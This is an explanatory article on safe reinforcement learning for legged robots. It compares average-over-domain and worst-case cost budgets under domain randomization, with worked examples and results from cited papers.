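# Domain randomization for safety constraints: keeping a cost budget across simulator parameters

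## Safety budgets and simulators with randomized parameters

Domain randomization is a method for training robot controllers in simulation so that they also work on the physical machine. Engineers rarely know a robot's friction, mass or motor strength exactly, so they train a single controller in many copies of a simulator, each with slightly different values, and hope that the real values lie among them. A safety constraint requires the controller to keep some measured harm, such as collisions or overloaded joints, under a fixed limit while it does its task. Combining the two is difficult because a controller can stay under the limit on average across the simulated copies but exceed it in a few, and nobody knows beforehand which copy is closest to the real robot.

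### Reward, cost and budget

These controllers learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. At every step, the robot's sensors report its state, such as joint angles and speeds, and a rule called the policy (usually a neural network) chooses an action. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that grows with progress on the task. A run from start to finish is an episode. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward per episode.

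Nothing in this scheme prevents a robot from earning reward through dangerous behavior. A common remedy is to subtract penalties from the reward. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, with a task reward that combines 21 weighted terms. The weight is −5.0 for a joint past its position limit, −1.0 for contact by any part other than the feet, and −0.01 for excess torque. The designer chooses these weights before training to set the trade-off between speed and harm, and finds out afterwards how much harm results.

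With a budget, the designer states the acceptable harm directly. A second number, the cost, records unsafe events separately from the reward, and the budget, written d, is the largest expected total cost that the policy may incur. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the problem in its standard form:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward and C(π) is its expected total cost. "Expected" means averaged over many episodes, because the starting position, the physics and the policy's choices can all be random. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The problem is feasible if at least one policy meets the budget.

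What counts as a cost depends on the machine. Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, worked with Bolt, a small, armless two-legged robot that stands on points instead of feet. Their safety costs cover a knee or the body hitting the ground, the robot turning upside down, and any foot force, joint torque, joint speed or joint acceleration above its limit.

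As and colleagues discount future costs, multiplying a cost that occurs t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) instead sets the budget on the plain sum over an episode, and then has to convert it before comparing it with discounted estimates. In a 20-second episode with 50 decisions a second and a cost of 0.1 at every step, the plain sum is 100, while the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 is about 10. With a budget of 25, the cost of this behaviour exceeds the budget if it is measured by the plain sum but stays within it if it is discounted.

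### How a multiplier enforces the budget

Most training methods can only push one number up. The usual solution therefore folds the cost into the reward at a price that changes during training. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is never negative, and the number to push up is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure as alternating between improving the policy at the current penalty weight λ and adjusting λ. When the measured cost exceeds the budget d, λ rises and unsafe actions are penalized more heavily. When the cost drops below d, λ falls and the policy has more room to pursue reward. For example, if each adjustment is 0.01 times the measured cost minus a budget of 25, a cost of 45 raises λ by 0.2 and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle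 Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the cost is the power the vehicle draws, this mechanism replaces a hand-set energy weight with one found separately for each vehicle and task. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* points out that the cost tends to swing around the budget before it settles, because λ accumulates past violations. If no policy can meet the budget, λ rises until it reaches whatever cap the engineers have set.

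### Domain randomization step by step

Training in simulation is fast and breaks no hardware, but simulators only approximate reality. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) attributes the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour, to omitted physics, wrong parameter values and the coarse time steps of numerical integration. For example, simulators often understate friction, so the learned motor commands may be too weak to get the real robot moving. A policy trained only in the nominal simulator, which is set to the engineers' best guess, can also learn behaviours that fail outside it.

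Domain randomization makes such tricks unprofitable by never letting the policy settle into one simulator. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary (together written ξ), a range for each, and a training distribution μ, which gives the probability of drawing each value in the range.
2. Draw a few thousand sets of parameters from μ and load one set into each simulator.
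3. Run the same policy in all the simulators in parallel and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
4. Pool the records and use them to update the one policy and, where there is a budget, the multiplier.
5. Draw new parameters for later episodes and repeat until the policy stops improving. Then copy it to the robot.

Graphics processors speed up the third step by running thousands of simulations in parallel. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,096 humanoids at once on one card. Huang and colleagues ran 4,096 on each of eight cards, in 20-second episodes, and finished training in about 15 hours.

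Most researchers redraw the parameters once per episode, though Muratore and colleagues note that this practice has no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing at every time step would make the training signal much noisier and can make the simulated physics unrealistic. They give the example of a stack of cubes, which lose contact or overlap if their sizes change in the middle of a run. Huang and colleagues mix schedules. Each simulated robot gets a base mass up to 5 kg above or below nominal and a centre of mass up to 5 cm off, and keeps both throughout training. Other quantities change at each reset, and each robot gets a random shove every 5 to 10 seconds.

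For Bolt, Roux and colleagues drew these values uniformly, so that every value in a range was equally likely:

| Simulator parameter | Range | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.4 to 1.5 | from a fairly slick floor to a very grippy one |
| Terrain height noise | 0 to 2 cm | small bumps underfoot |
| Mass of the robot's parts | 0.8 to 1.2 × nominal | up to 20% lighter or heavier |
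| Inertia of the robot's parts | 0.8 to 1.2 × nominal | easier or harder to rotate |
| Centre of mass of the body | −2 to +2 cm | weight slightly off-centre |
| Joint friction coefficient | 0.01 to 0.1 | looser or stiffer joints |
| Actuation delay | 0 to 2 simulation steps | motors that respond late |

They found that two of the parameters, joint friction and delay, were indispensable. Without an accurate model of joint friction, the real robot lost its balance and collapsed as soon as they deployed it. The other parameters improved robustness in general. Researchers disagree about where the end points of such ranges should come from.

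The policy isn't told which simulator it is in and can at best guess from how the robot responds. For example, the sprinting policy of Huang and colleagues takes the last ten sets of sensor readings as input, which contain some information about the dynamics. As and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, only policies with this kind of memory can achieve everything that randomized training could, though they study memoryless policies for simplicity.

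Pooling the records in step 4 has a consequence that is easy to overlook. When cost is part of the pool, the constraint that training enforces is a constraint on the pool:

maximize E[J(π, ξ)] subject to E[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d, with ξ drawn from μ

E is the average over the training distribution. Engineers get this average constraint if they add a budget to domain randomization and change nothing else.

### One policy on three floors

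Suppose that a walking robot will work on one of three floors, and that only friction is uncertain. The floor may be grippy, normal or slippery, and training treats the three as equally likely. The cost adds 1 for every step at which a knee or the body touches the ground, the total is a plain sum over the episode, and the budget is 25. After training, the single policy has these expected costs:

| Floor | Expected cost | Within the budget of 25? |
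|---|---|---|
| Grippy | 5 | yes |
| Normal | 10 | yes |
| Slippery | 45 | no |
| Average of the three | 20 | yes |

The policy's average cost of 20 is within the budget of 25, but its cost on the slippery floor is 45. The multiplier λ cannot correct this violation because it is updated using only the average. Since the average is under budget, λ falls, which weakens the penalty on the policy's costs.

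The verdict also depends on μ. Let p be the slippery floor's share of the training distribution and let the other two floors split the rest equally, so that together they contribute an average of 7.5. The average constraint then holds as long as

7.5 (1 − p) + 45 p ≤ 25

which means p ≤ 17.5 / 37.5, or about 47 percent. If the slippery floor makes up half of the draws, the same policy fails, with an average of 26.25. If it makes up a tenth, the average is a comfortable 11.25. In none of these cases does the robot walk any differently on any floor.

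As and colleagues give two reasons why the cost in simulation can understate the cost on the real system, and both could apply in the example. First, the simulated cost is an average over floors, and the real floor may be the slippery one. Second, the simulator has limited precision. The real floor might be wet carpet, which deforms and grips unevenly, so no single friction number would reproduce it.

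### What a budget permits

A budget on expected total cost allows some unsafe events by design. Even on the grippy floor, the policy touches down five times in an average episode without violating the budget. *FISAR* (2020) compares this kind of limit to a video game in which the player can take a certain number of hits before losing. The comparison fits wear and tear, since a gearbox survives a known number of overloads, but it doesn't fit a staircase, where a single fall can cause serious damage.

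The limit is looser still because it applies to expected cost. A policy that exactly meets a budget of 25 might touch the floor about 25 times in every episode, or it might have 39 clean episodes out of 40 and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth lying on the floor.

A never-enter rule is stricter. It forbids certain states entirely or, in the form that *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys, sets a hard limit on the cost of every step. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the usual CMDP is incompatible with such rules, because designers usually choose a budget above zero and so accept some positive average cost. It adds that finding a workable budget often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment.

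A cost budget and a ban on forbidden steps are related when the budget is small. FISAR sets the cost to 1 for a forbidden step and 0 otherwise, and sums it without discounting over an episode of fixed length. With a budget of 0, no episode may contain a forbidden step, except with probability zero. A budget d between 0 and 1 caps the probability that an episode contains any forbidden step, so d = 0.01 allows at most one such episode in a hundred. A budget of 1 or more does not limit this probability. The constraint that Roux and colleagues placed on the Bolt robot has a related form. It limits the probability, over the steps the robot goes through, that a given cost is above zero, so it restricts the share of bad steps without banning them.

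A budget of zero would also solve most of the problem with the three floors. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero requires zero cost on every floor, and the average constraint is then as strict as a separate constraint on each floor. But a machine that has to walk, turn and recover from shoves often can't achieve zero cost, and training can only estimate the cost from a finite number of episodes, so the choice of constraint still matters in practice.

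### Four ways to secure the budget

Researchers disagree about how to handle the slippery floor. Some keep the average constraint, which fits existing training methods and treats the budget as a limit on average harm across the conditions the robot may meet. Others require the cost to stay within the budget at every parameter value in the range, a worst-case constraint that the policy above fails because of its cost of 45. A third group keeps the average constraint but adds a safety margin, for instance by adding extra cost wherever simulators with different parameters predict different outcomes. A fourth group puts the choice of range first, arguing that no constraint can protect against a floor that training never included or sampled too rarely to matter.

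## The view that the average cost over the range is the right constraint

Engineers who defend the average constraint argue that it is reasonable and that existing methods can already enforce it. Maximizing average reward over the training distribution μ is ordinary domain randomization. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, scores a policy by its average return over the whole family of simulators. The average constraint averages cost in the same way and requires the result to stay within the budget d.

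### One estimate and one multiplier

Constrained learning methods are designed for a single decision process, whereas domain randomization involves thousands. The methods still apply because the draw of ξ can be treated as part of an episode's randomness, like the starting pose. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model randomized training as a latent Markov decision process, in which the simulator is chosen at random at the start of each episode and the choice is hidden. E[C(π, ξ)] ≤ d is then an ordinary budget on one process, and any CMDP solver can handle it.

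Training estimates the average cost from the pool:

Ĉ = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N) / N

Here C_i is the total cost of an episode in simulator i, and N is the number of simulators. Comparing Ĉ with d sets a single multiplier λ for all simulators, so a knee touching the ground reduces the policy's reward by the same amount on a slippery floor as on a grippy one.

The average over the range is also the cost that parallel simulation measures most precisely, because it pools episodes from every simulator. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 40, the average of one episode from each of 4,096 simulators has a standard error of 40/√4096, or about 0.6, which is small next to a budget of 25. But the estimate for one particular combination of friction, mass and delay may rest on a single episode, with a standard error of 40.

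### The practical case

The average constraint requires very little new machinery. Engineers record the cost alongside the reward, usually add a network that predicts future cost, and update one multiplier. As and colleagues, who criticize the average constraint, concede this point, observing that robust optimization methods, which plan for the worst case, typically require practitioners to alter their training pipelines significantly and are less common in practice as a result.

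The other argument concerns performance. Suppose a delivery robot meets ice on one floor in a hundred and can't tell in advance which one. A fast gait covers 1.5 metres a second, with a cost of 10 on ordinary floors and 400 on ice. A cautious gait covers 0.7 metres a second and keeps the cost at 20 everywhere. The fast gait has an average cost of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 400 = 13.9, well within a budget of 25. A constraint at every parameter value would rule it out because it exceeds the budget on ice, and the robot would walk at less than half the speed on the 99 ordinary floors.

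Whether that is a good trade depends on what the cost measures. A high cost on ice is tolerable if it measures steps with an overheated motor, but few people would accept 400 collisions with passers-by just because ice is rare.

### Limits on walking robots

Legged locomotion is the main practical use of constraints with domain randomization. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for seven robots, six four-legged and one two-legged, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. They randomized sensor noise, motor friction, the low-level joint controller's gains, the position and collision shape of the feet, ground friction and control delay. They drew new values either at the start of an episode or at every time step.

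They kept only three reward terms and moved the rest of the specification into eleven constraints. Six of these limit how often something undesirable happens. For joint position, the cost of a step is the fraction of joints outside their allowed range, and the average cost per step may not exceed 0.025. On a robot with twelve joints, this limit allows one joint to be out of range in 30 percent of steps. The other five limit the average of a physical quantity, such as the speed at which feet slide along the ground.

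The table lists the six event constraints and the average cost of each in simulated training. It also gives the average over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking by Raibo, a four-legged robot, for the costs that Raibo's own sensors could measure.

| Constraint | Limit | Seven robots, simulation | Raibo, simulation | Raibo, hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
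| Joint velocity | 0.025 | 0.000 to 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.000 to 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Contact other than by the feet | 0.025 | 0.002 to 0.008 | 0.002 | not measured |
| Body height and tilt | 0.025 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.009 | not measured |
| Mismatch with the intended gait | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.16 | not measured |

All the measured values are within their limits, including those from hardware. That is good evidence that an average constraint can still hold on a real robot. It is weaker evidence that the constraint holds across the range, because each figure is an average. We can't tell from a joint-position cost of 0.015 whether the robot did equally well at low and high friction. The hardware data also come from one robot and leave out non-foot contact, which is closest to what people usually mean by an accident.

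The method has no multiplier. Kim and colleagues add to the reward a logarithmic barrier for each constraint k:

J(π) + Σ log(d_k − C_k(π)) / t

The logarithm makes the penalty for one more unit of cost 1 / (t (d_k − C_k)), which rises steeply as the cost C_k approaches its limit d_k. With t = 100, this penalty is 0.01 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when the gap is only 0.01. It never drops to zero, which helps to explain why the costs in the table tend to end up well inside the limits. The budget held partly because t was well chosen. Raising t to 1,000 concentrated the penalty close to the limit, and the robot then broke one constraint, with its measure of unwanted bouncing, rolling and pitching reaching 0.45 against a limit of 0.35. Lowering t to 10 cut the joint-position cost to 0.004, but the robot followed speed commands less well.

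Kim and colleagues imposed the constraints on a "teacher" policy, which receives information available only in simulation, such as the exact friction. They then trained a "student" policy, which receives only sensor readings, to copy the teacher's actions. The student runs on the robot, and its guarantee is weaker because no constraint applies to it directly. It stays within the limits only as far as it copies the teacher well.

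### Terminations in place of a multiplier

A simpler method followed a year later. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, replaced the multiplier with a chance of losing all future reward. At each step the method computes a termination probability

δ = max over constraints i of p_i × min(excess_i / scale_i, 1)

The excess is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i (zero if it doesn't), the scale is a running average of the largest excess in recent training batches, and p_i is a ceiling the engineers choose. Training multiplies all later rewards by 1 − δ, although the simulated robot keeps walking.

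For example, with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, a scale of 2 and a ceiling of 0.25, a torque of 3.5 gives δ = 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.0625, so the policy loses about 6 percent of its remaining reward. If the torque stays at 3.5 for ten steps, the policy loses nearly half. Chane-Sane and colleagues set the ceiling to 1 for knee or body collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they applied a ceiling of 1 to every constraint, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never collects any reward to learn from.

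They trained policies for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, in 4,096 parallel simulators with random variation in the dynamics and observations. On flat ground in simulation, the policies exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time and earned more reward than a penalty-based method they reimplemented, which exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time. They then ran the policies on the real robot over an obstacle course, with ten attempts per obstacle for each of four training runs. The version that treated the walking task as a set of constraints succeeded in 90.6 percent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 1.7 percent of the time. A version that rewarded the walking task instead succeeded in 79.4 percent of attempts and exceeded the limit 0.5 percent of the time.

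The 1.7 percent is also an average. The figure was 0.5 percent on stairs from the front, 1.2 percent on a slope, 1.8 percent on stairs taken sideways, and 3.4 percent, twice the average, on a platform nearly as high as the robot.

The formula has no budget d, so an engineer who needs violations below 1 percent has to adjust the ceilings and measure the result. The scale is also shared by all simulators. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) points out that the method keeps a single scale for each constraint, estimated from the largest violations anywhere in the task. A few slippery simulators with huge violations could therefore raise the scale for all of them. If the scale in the example above went from 2 to 10, the same half newton-metre of excess would take away about 1 percent of the policy's future reward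 instead of 6 percent.

The approach has since moved from four-legged robots to humanoids. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that begins at 70 percent of each limit and trained with randomized dynamics. They deployed the policy on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, over several indoor and outdoor surfaces. On the real robot, the upper body's action rate, which measures how abruptly the commands change, was 2.5 times lower than under a policy rewarded for smoothness, and its acceleration was 2.18 times lower. These figures don't show how much of the time the robot exceeded a limit. Panchal and colleagues still regard constrained training on humanoid hardware as an open challenge, because fewer policies are feasible for a humanoid, and limits that work for four-legged robots often make a humanoid overcautious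 or stop training from converging.

*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) counts violations on hardware in a test of a safety filter that corrects a policy's commands. Without the filter, the policy averaged 10.04 violations a second on the real robot, mostly of torque limits, against 3.14 torque violations a second in simulation. The experiment didn't test the average constraint, but it shows how much a violation rate can differ between simulation and hardware. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly expect constrained policies trained in simulation to break constraints unpredictably once deployed.

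### When a randomized policy transfers

The theory of Chen and colleagues gives conditions under which a policy with the best average reward also does well on the real system. They assume that the real system is one of the simulators in the range, that training draws the simulators uniformly, and that it finds the best possible policy for the average. They then bound the loss of reward, meaning the difference between what the best policy for the real system would earn and what the randomized policy earns there. (They call this loss the sim-to-real gap, which is a narrower use of the term than the usual one.)

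The bounds depend on the number of simulators M, the number of steps H in an episode and the diameter D, which is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another under the fastest policy. If D is unbounded, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate for any policy. Requiring D to be bounded excludes many of the failures that safety constraints are meant to prevent. For example, a robot that has snapped a leg can't get back to standing in any number of steps.

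When D is finite and every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. When some simulators may be nearly identical, it grows roughly as

D √(M³ H log(MH))

The policy then loses only a little over ten times as much reward in an episode a hundred times longer, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a loss of order √(DMH) in the hardest cases. For continuous ranges, such as friction between 0.4 and 1.5, they also require reward to change smoothly with the parameters near the real system. Their bound then divides by the probability that training draws a simulator close to the real one, so it is weak if such simulators are rare under μ.

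The factor M comes from averaging. Suppose some policy loses at most K on every simulator, which makes its average loss at most K. Because the randomized policy has the best average reward, its average loss is also at most K, and its losses over all M simulators sum to at most M × K. Each loss measures the distance from the best possible reward on that simulator, so none can be negative. In the worst case, the whole sum falls on one simulator, which may be the real one.

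### How memory identifies the hidden parameter

These bounds require a policy that uses the episode's history. A policy with memory can infer from the robot's responses which simulator it is probably in. Suppose a foot slips in 10 percent of steps on a normal floor and 50 percent on a slippery one, and it slips in three of the first five steps. That sequence is about 39 times as probable on the slippery floor (0.5⁵ against 0.1³ × 0.9²). If both floors were equally likely at the start, a policy with memory can act as if the floor were slippery and shorten the robot's stride. A policy that receives only the current joint angles can't combine the five observations and has to use a compromise gait throughout.

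Chen and colleagues use this idea in their proof for simulators that differ clearly. They construct a policy that visits the most informative situations, eliminates the simulators that fit the observations badly, and then follows the best policy for the remaining simulator. By the averaging argument, the randomized policy can't do much worse. They note that without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to episode length.

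Some practical systems have this kind of memory. The student policy of Kim and colleagues uses a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and learns to estimate a compressed version of the hidden information, including friction, from past sensor readings. The Solo-12 policy, by contrast, receives only the current joint positions and velocities, its last action, the speed command and, on rough ground, the shape of the terrain.

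However, the theory doesn't carry over to cost, because all the bounds concern reward. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), a later paper in the same setting, also defines the gap in terms of reward. Combining cost and reward with a fixed λ wouldn't fix this, because the bound would then cover only the combined score, and a policy could offset a high cost on the real system with a high reward. Identification also incurs cost. For example, slipping is the quickest way to learn that a floor is slippery, and a slip loses little reward over a long episode but may use up much of a small budget.

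### Low cost on some floors offsets high cost on others

The main objection is that the average can stay within budget while the cost in one simulator exceeds it, as happened on the slippery floor. The average constraint does limit these violations, because costs are never negative. If the average is at most d, the cost can reach k times d on no more than 1/k of the training distribution. With a budget of 25, at most a tenth of the draws can have a cost of 250 or more. With M equally likely simulators, no single cost can exceed M × d, which is 75 for three floors. To guarantee a cost of at most 25 on each of three floors this way, engineers would have to cut the average budget to 25/3, or about 8. For a continuous range, the average constraint doesn't limit the cost at any single parameter value.

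Better identification of the floor wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a policy with memory recognizes the slippery floor at once and can cross it carefully at a cost of 15 or quickly at a cost of 45, and that crossing quickly earns 9 more reward. If λ is 0.2, the penalty for the extra 30 units of cost is only 6, so training favours the quick crossing. The same λ applies to every floor and no floor has its own budget, so the policy incurs cost wherever it brings the most reward.

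There is little evidence on how uneven costs are in practice because most researchers publish only averages. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), on a robot that walks and handles objects, is an exception. In simulation, the policy broke one soft constraint 11.66 percent of the time on the easiest terrain and 15.14 percent on the hardest. For a limit on joint deviation, the rate rose from 5.22 to 8.16 percent, while the rates for torque and foot-contact constraints barely changed. A spread of this size would worry few engineers, but it concerns terrain rather than hidden parameters such as friction, and the Solo-12 results on the platform show that the spread can be larger.

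### Whether μ expresses what engineers believe

Defenders answer that the objection misreads the average, because μ describes what the engineers believe about the real system before deployment. As and colleagues describe μ as a prior for the real, unknown parameters, and *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* calls the policy with the best average reward the optimal Bayes policy, meaning the best choice given those beliefs. If μ is right, the average cost over μ is the expected cost on the real robot, given what the engineers know. Enforcing the budget at a parameter value they consider very unlikely would then mean giving up reward for protection they don't think they need.

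The reply works best for a large fleet whose working conditions are distributed like μ, because the company that runs the fleet then gets the average cost it asked for. It works less well for a single robot. The friction in one warehouse is fixed, and the people who work there bear the cost at that value, not the average over the values the engineers thought possible.

The case for constraining the average also depends on whether someone chose μ to represent a belief about real conditions. The uniform distributions in common use are mostly chosen for convenience. Roux and colleagues drew ground friction for the Bolt robot uniformly between 0.4 and 1.5, which puts about 9 percent of the draws below 0.5. Drawing the logarithm of friction uniformly over the same range seems just as neutral, but puts about 17 percent below 0.5. Kim and colleagues chose their terrains to make learning easier,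 with equal shares for five types and a difficulty that increased as the policy improved. Such distributions may work very well for teaching a robot to walk, but the average cost over them is not a forecast of the cost on any real site. An engineer who has measured friction at several hundred sites can defend the average much more easily.

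## The view that the budget must hold at every parameter value

A robot that works on a slippery floor gets no benefit from its low cost on grippy ones. Engineers who start from this observation replace the average over the training distribution with a maximum over the range:

maximize E[J(π, ξ)] subject to max C(π, ξ) ≤ d, where the maximum covers every ξ in the range

The policy from the three-floor example violates this worst-case constraint however rare slippery floors are in training, because the constraint no longer includes the probabilities μ. The budget still limits the average cost over episodes, now at each ξ, not the cost of any single episode.

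In *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) argue for this constraint with transfer to real machines in mind. They object that domain randomization offers no guarantees, and they want to certify before deployment that the worst-case total cost stays within the budget.

### One constraint per simulator

A friction range contains infinitely many values, so training has to work with a sample of them, ξ₁ to ξ_N. The maximum then becomes N separate constraints, C(π, ξᵢ) ≤ d for each i, and each constraint gets its own multiplier. The number to push up is

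(1/N) Σ [J(π, ξᵢ) − λᵢ (C(π, ξᵢ) − d)]

One training loop runs as follows.

1. Draw N parameter settings and keep them for many updates. With 4,096 parallel simulators and N = 16, each setting gets 256 simulators.
2. Run the policy everywhere and average the episode costs separately for each setting, which gives an estimate Ĉᵢ.
3. Add 0.01 × (Ĉᵢ − d) to each λᵢ, and reset it to zero if it turns negative.
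4. In the simulators with setting i, replace the reward r of each step with r − λᵢ × c, where c is the cost of that step.
5. Update the one shared policy on the pooled records, and repeat until every Ĉᵢ is within the budget and the reward stops improving.

The costs of 5 and 10 on the grippy and normal floors keep the multipliers for those floors at zero. The multiplier for the slippery floor, where the cost is 45, rises by 0.2 at each update and reaches 2 after ten updates at that cost. A knee contact on the slippery floor then reduces the reward by 2, while the same contact on the grippy floor doesn't reduce it.

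Giving the slippery floor its own multiplier changes the outcome for the policy with memory, which hurried across that floor under a shared multiplier of 0.2. The floor's multiplier rises to 0.3, where the penalty on the 30 extra units of cost from hurrying equals the 9 extra units of reward. The best policy within the budget then hurries across the slippery floor in one episode out of three, which raises its average cost there from 15, the cost of a careful crossing, to the budget of 25. A policy without memory can't adjust its gait for the slippery floor alone, so that floor's multiplier changes its gait on all three floors.

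Separate constraints need more data than a pooled one. With the standard deviation of 40 assumed earlier, 256 episodes give a standard error of 2.5, compared with 0.6 for all 4,096 episodes pooled. If every episode used a new setting, the highest of the 4,096 single-episode estimates would be far above 25 even if every true cost were 20. The usual practice of redrawing the parameters each episode therefore doesn't suit a separate multiplier for each setting. Engineers can keep a fixed set of settings, or divide the range into bins with one multiplier each, though each bin's constraint is still an average over the settings in it.

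The N constraints also leave out every value between the samples. It is a statistical question how many samples are needed to support a claim about the whole range. Instead of sampling, some researchers train a second network, an adversary, to find the dynamics that hurt the policy most.

### Joint constraints on learned models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) enforces a budget jointly over a sample of possible dynamics. The samples are learned models rather than simulator settings, because the robot learns on the real system and must stay within the budget in every episode of learning. The paper models the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives a best estimate of an unknown function and the uncertainty around it. Each draw from this process is one plausible version of how the system responds to every action in every state.

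The method draws M such versions before the first episode. After each episode, it clips every version to the range of behaviour that the data still allow. It then searches the policies whose cost is at most d − Δ in all M versions for the one with the highest reward under the best guess. A further constraint requires each run to be informative enough to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and learning stops when no policy within the safety constraints would be informative enough.

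The margin Δ is there because none of the M versions will match reality exactly. If the closest one differs from the true dynamics by at most ζ in each coordinate of the state, the required margin is

Δ = ζ √n T² c_max / σ

where n is the number of state coordinates, T the number of steps in an episode, c_max the highest possible cost of one step, and σ the size of the random noise in the dynamics. Take four coordinates, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1. The margin is then 200,000 × ζ, so a margin of 5 requires a version that is accurate to 0.000025. A larger ζ needs fewer samples but uses up more of the budget. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, every policy the method selects meets the budget with high probability. They acknowledge that the number of samples in the proof can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

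In simulation, the method learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five training runs for each task. It stayed within the budget at every iteration, while a version that enforced the constraint only on the best-guess dynamics exceeded the budget in both tasks. In another test, a remote-controlled race car drove around tyres, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. For this test, an ensemble (a group of neural networks trained on the same data) replaced the Gaussian process, and recorded driving data provided a starting policy. The joint constraint kept the car safe throughout, whereas a constraint on the ensemble's mean prediction led to higher costs during training. The race-car test is closer to the choice between an average and a worst-case constraint, but it is based on three runs.

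The same scheme works with simulators if the settings ξᵢ replace the learned models. However, real data narrow the set of learned models from episode to episode, while a randomization range stays as wide as the engineers made it. A learned model can also represent dynamics that no friction coefficient produces, within the limits of the Gaussian process prior.

### Constant parameters and changing dynamics

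A worst-case constraint must hold under the worst dynamics in a chosen set, called the uncertainty set. In domain randomization, this set normally contains one version of the dynamics for each parameter value ξ, and ξ stays hidden and fixed for the whole episode. Most of the theory instead uses a rectangular set, which allows the dynamics to take their worst value separately for every state and every action. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* that this lets the worst transition model differ from one time step to the next.

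Suppose a robot carries a load that sits slightly left or right of centre, and nobody knows which. A turn towards the heavy side costs 20 and a turn the other way costs 2. The route has one left turn and one right turn. The load doesn't move during the episode, so the total cost is 22 in either case, and the policy meets a budget of 25. With a rectangular set, the calculation puts the load on the left for the left turn and on the right for the right turn. The total is then 40 and the policy fails, although the robot could never incur that cost.

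The rectangular set is easier to compute with because the separate choices don't constrain each other. The worst-case future cost U from a state s, when the policy takes action a, follows from the worst-case costs of the states that can come next:

U(s) = c(s, a) + γ × max over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) U(s′)

Here P(s, a) contains the possible probability distributions p over next states s′. A computer can apply this rule to one state at a time and repeat it until the values settle. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* how rectangularity lets the classical algorithms for ordinary decision processes find optimal policies efficiently.

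With one hidden value for the whole episode, the rule no longer applies, because a load that sits on the left at the first turn must still sit there at the second. Measuring a given policy's worst-case cost across N simulators takes only N sets of episodes, but finding the best policy is hard. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that finding even a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set is a finite list of possible dynamics. No known method solves every large instance of an NP-hard problem in a manageable time. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a related version of the problem, in which evaluating a policy is easy.

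Kitamura and colleagues give a small example, with three states, two actions and two possible versions of the dynamics, in which training can go wrong. A policy that always takes the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and one that always takes the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. But every small change to the higher-cost policy increases its worst-case cost, so a method that improves the policy in small steps stays close to it. Training against the worst of several simulators could get stuck in the same way.

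Rectangular sets have another drawback, which is that engineers have to state their size in terms of probabilities. Russel and colleagues build a set for each state and action from n observed transitions. It contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed one add up to at most

ψ = √( (2/n) × log(S A 2^S / δ) )

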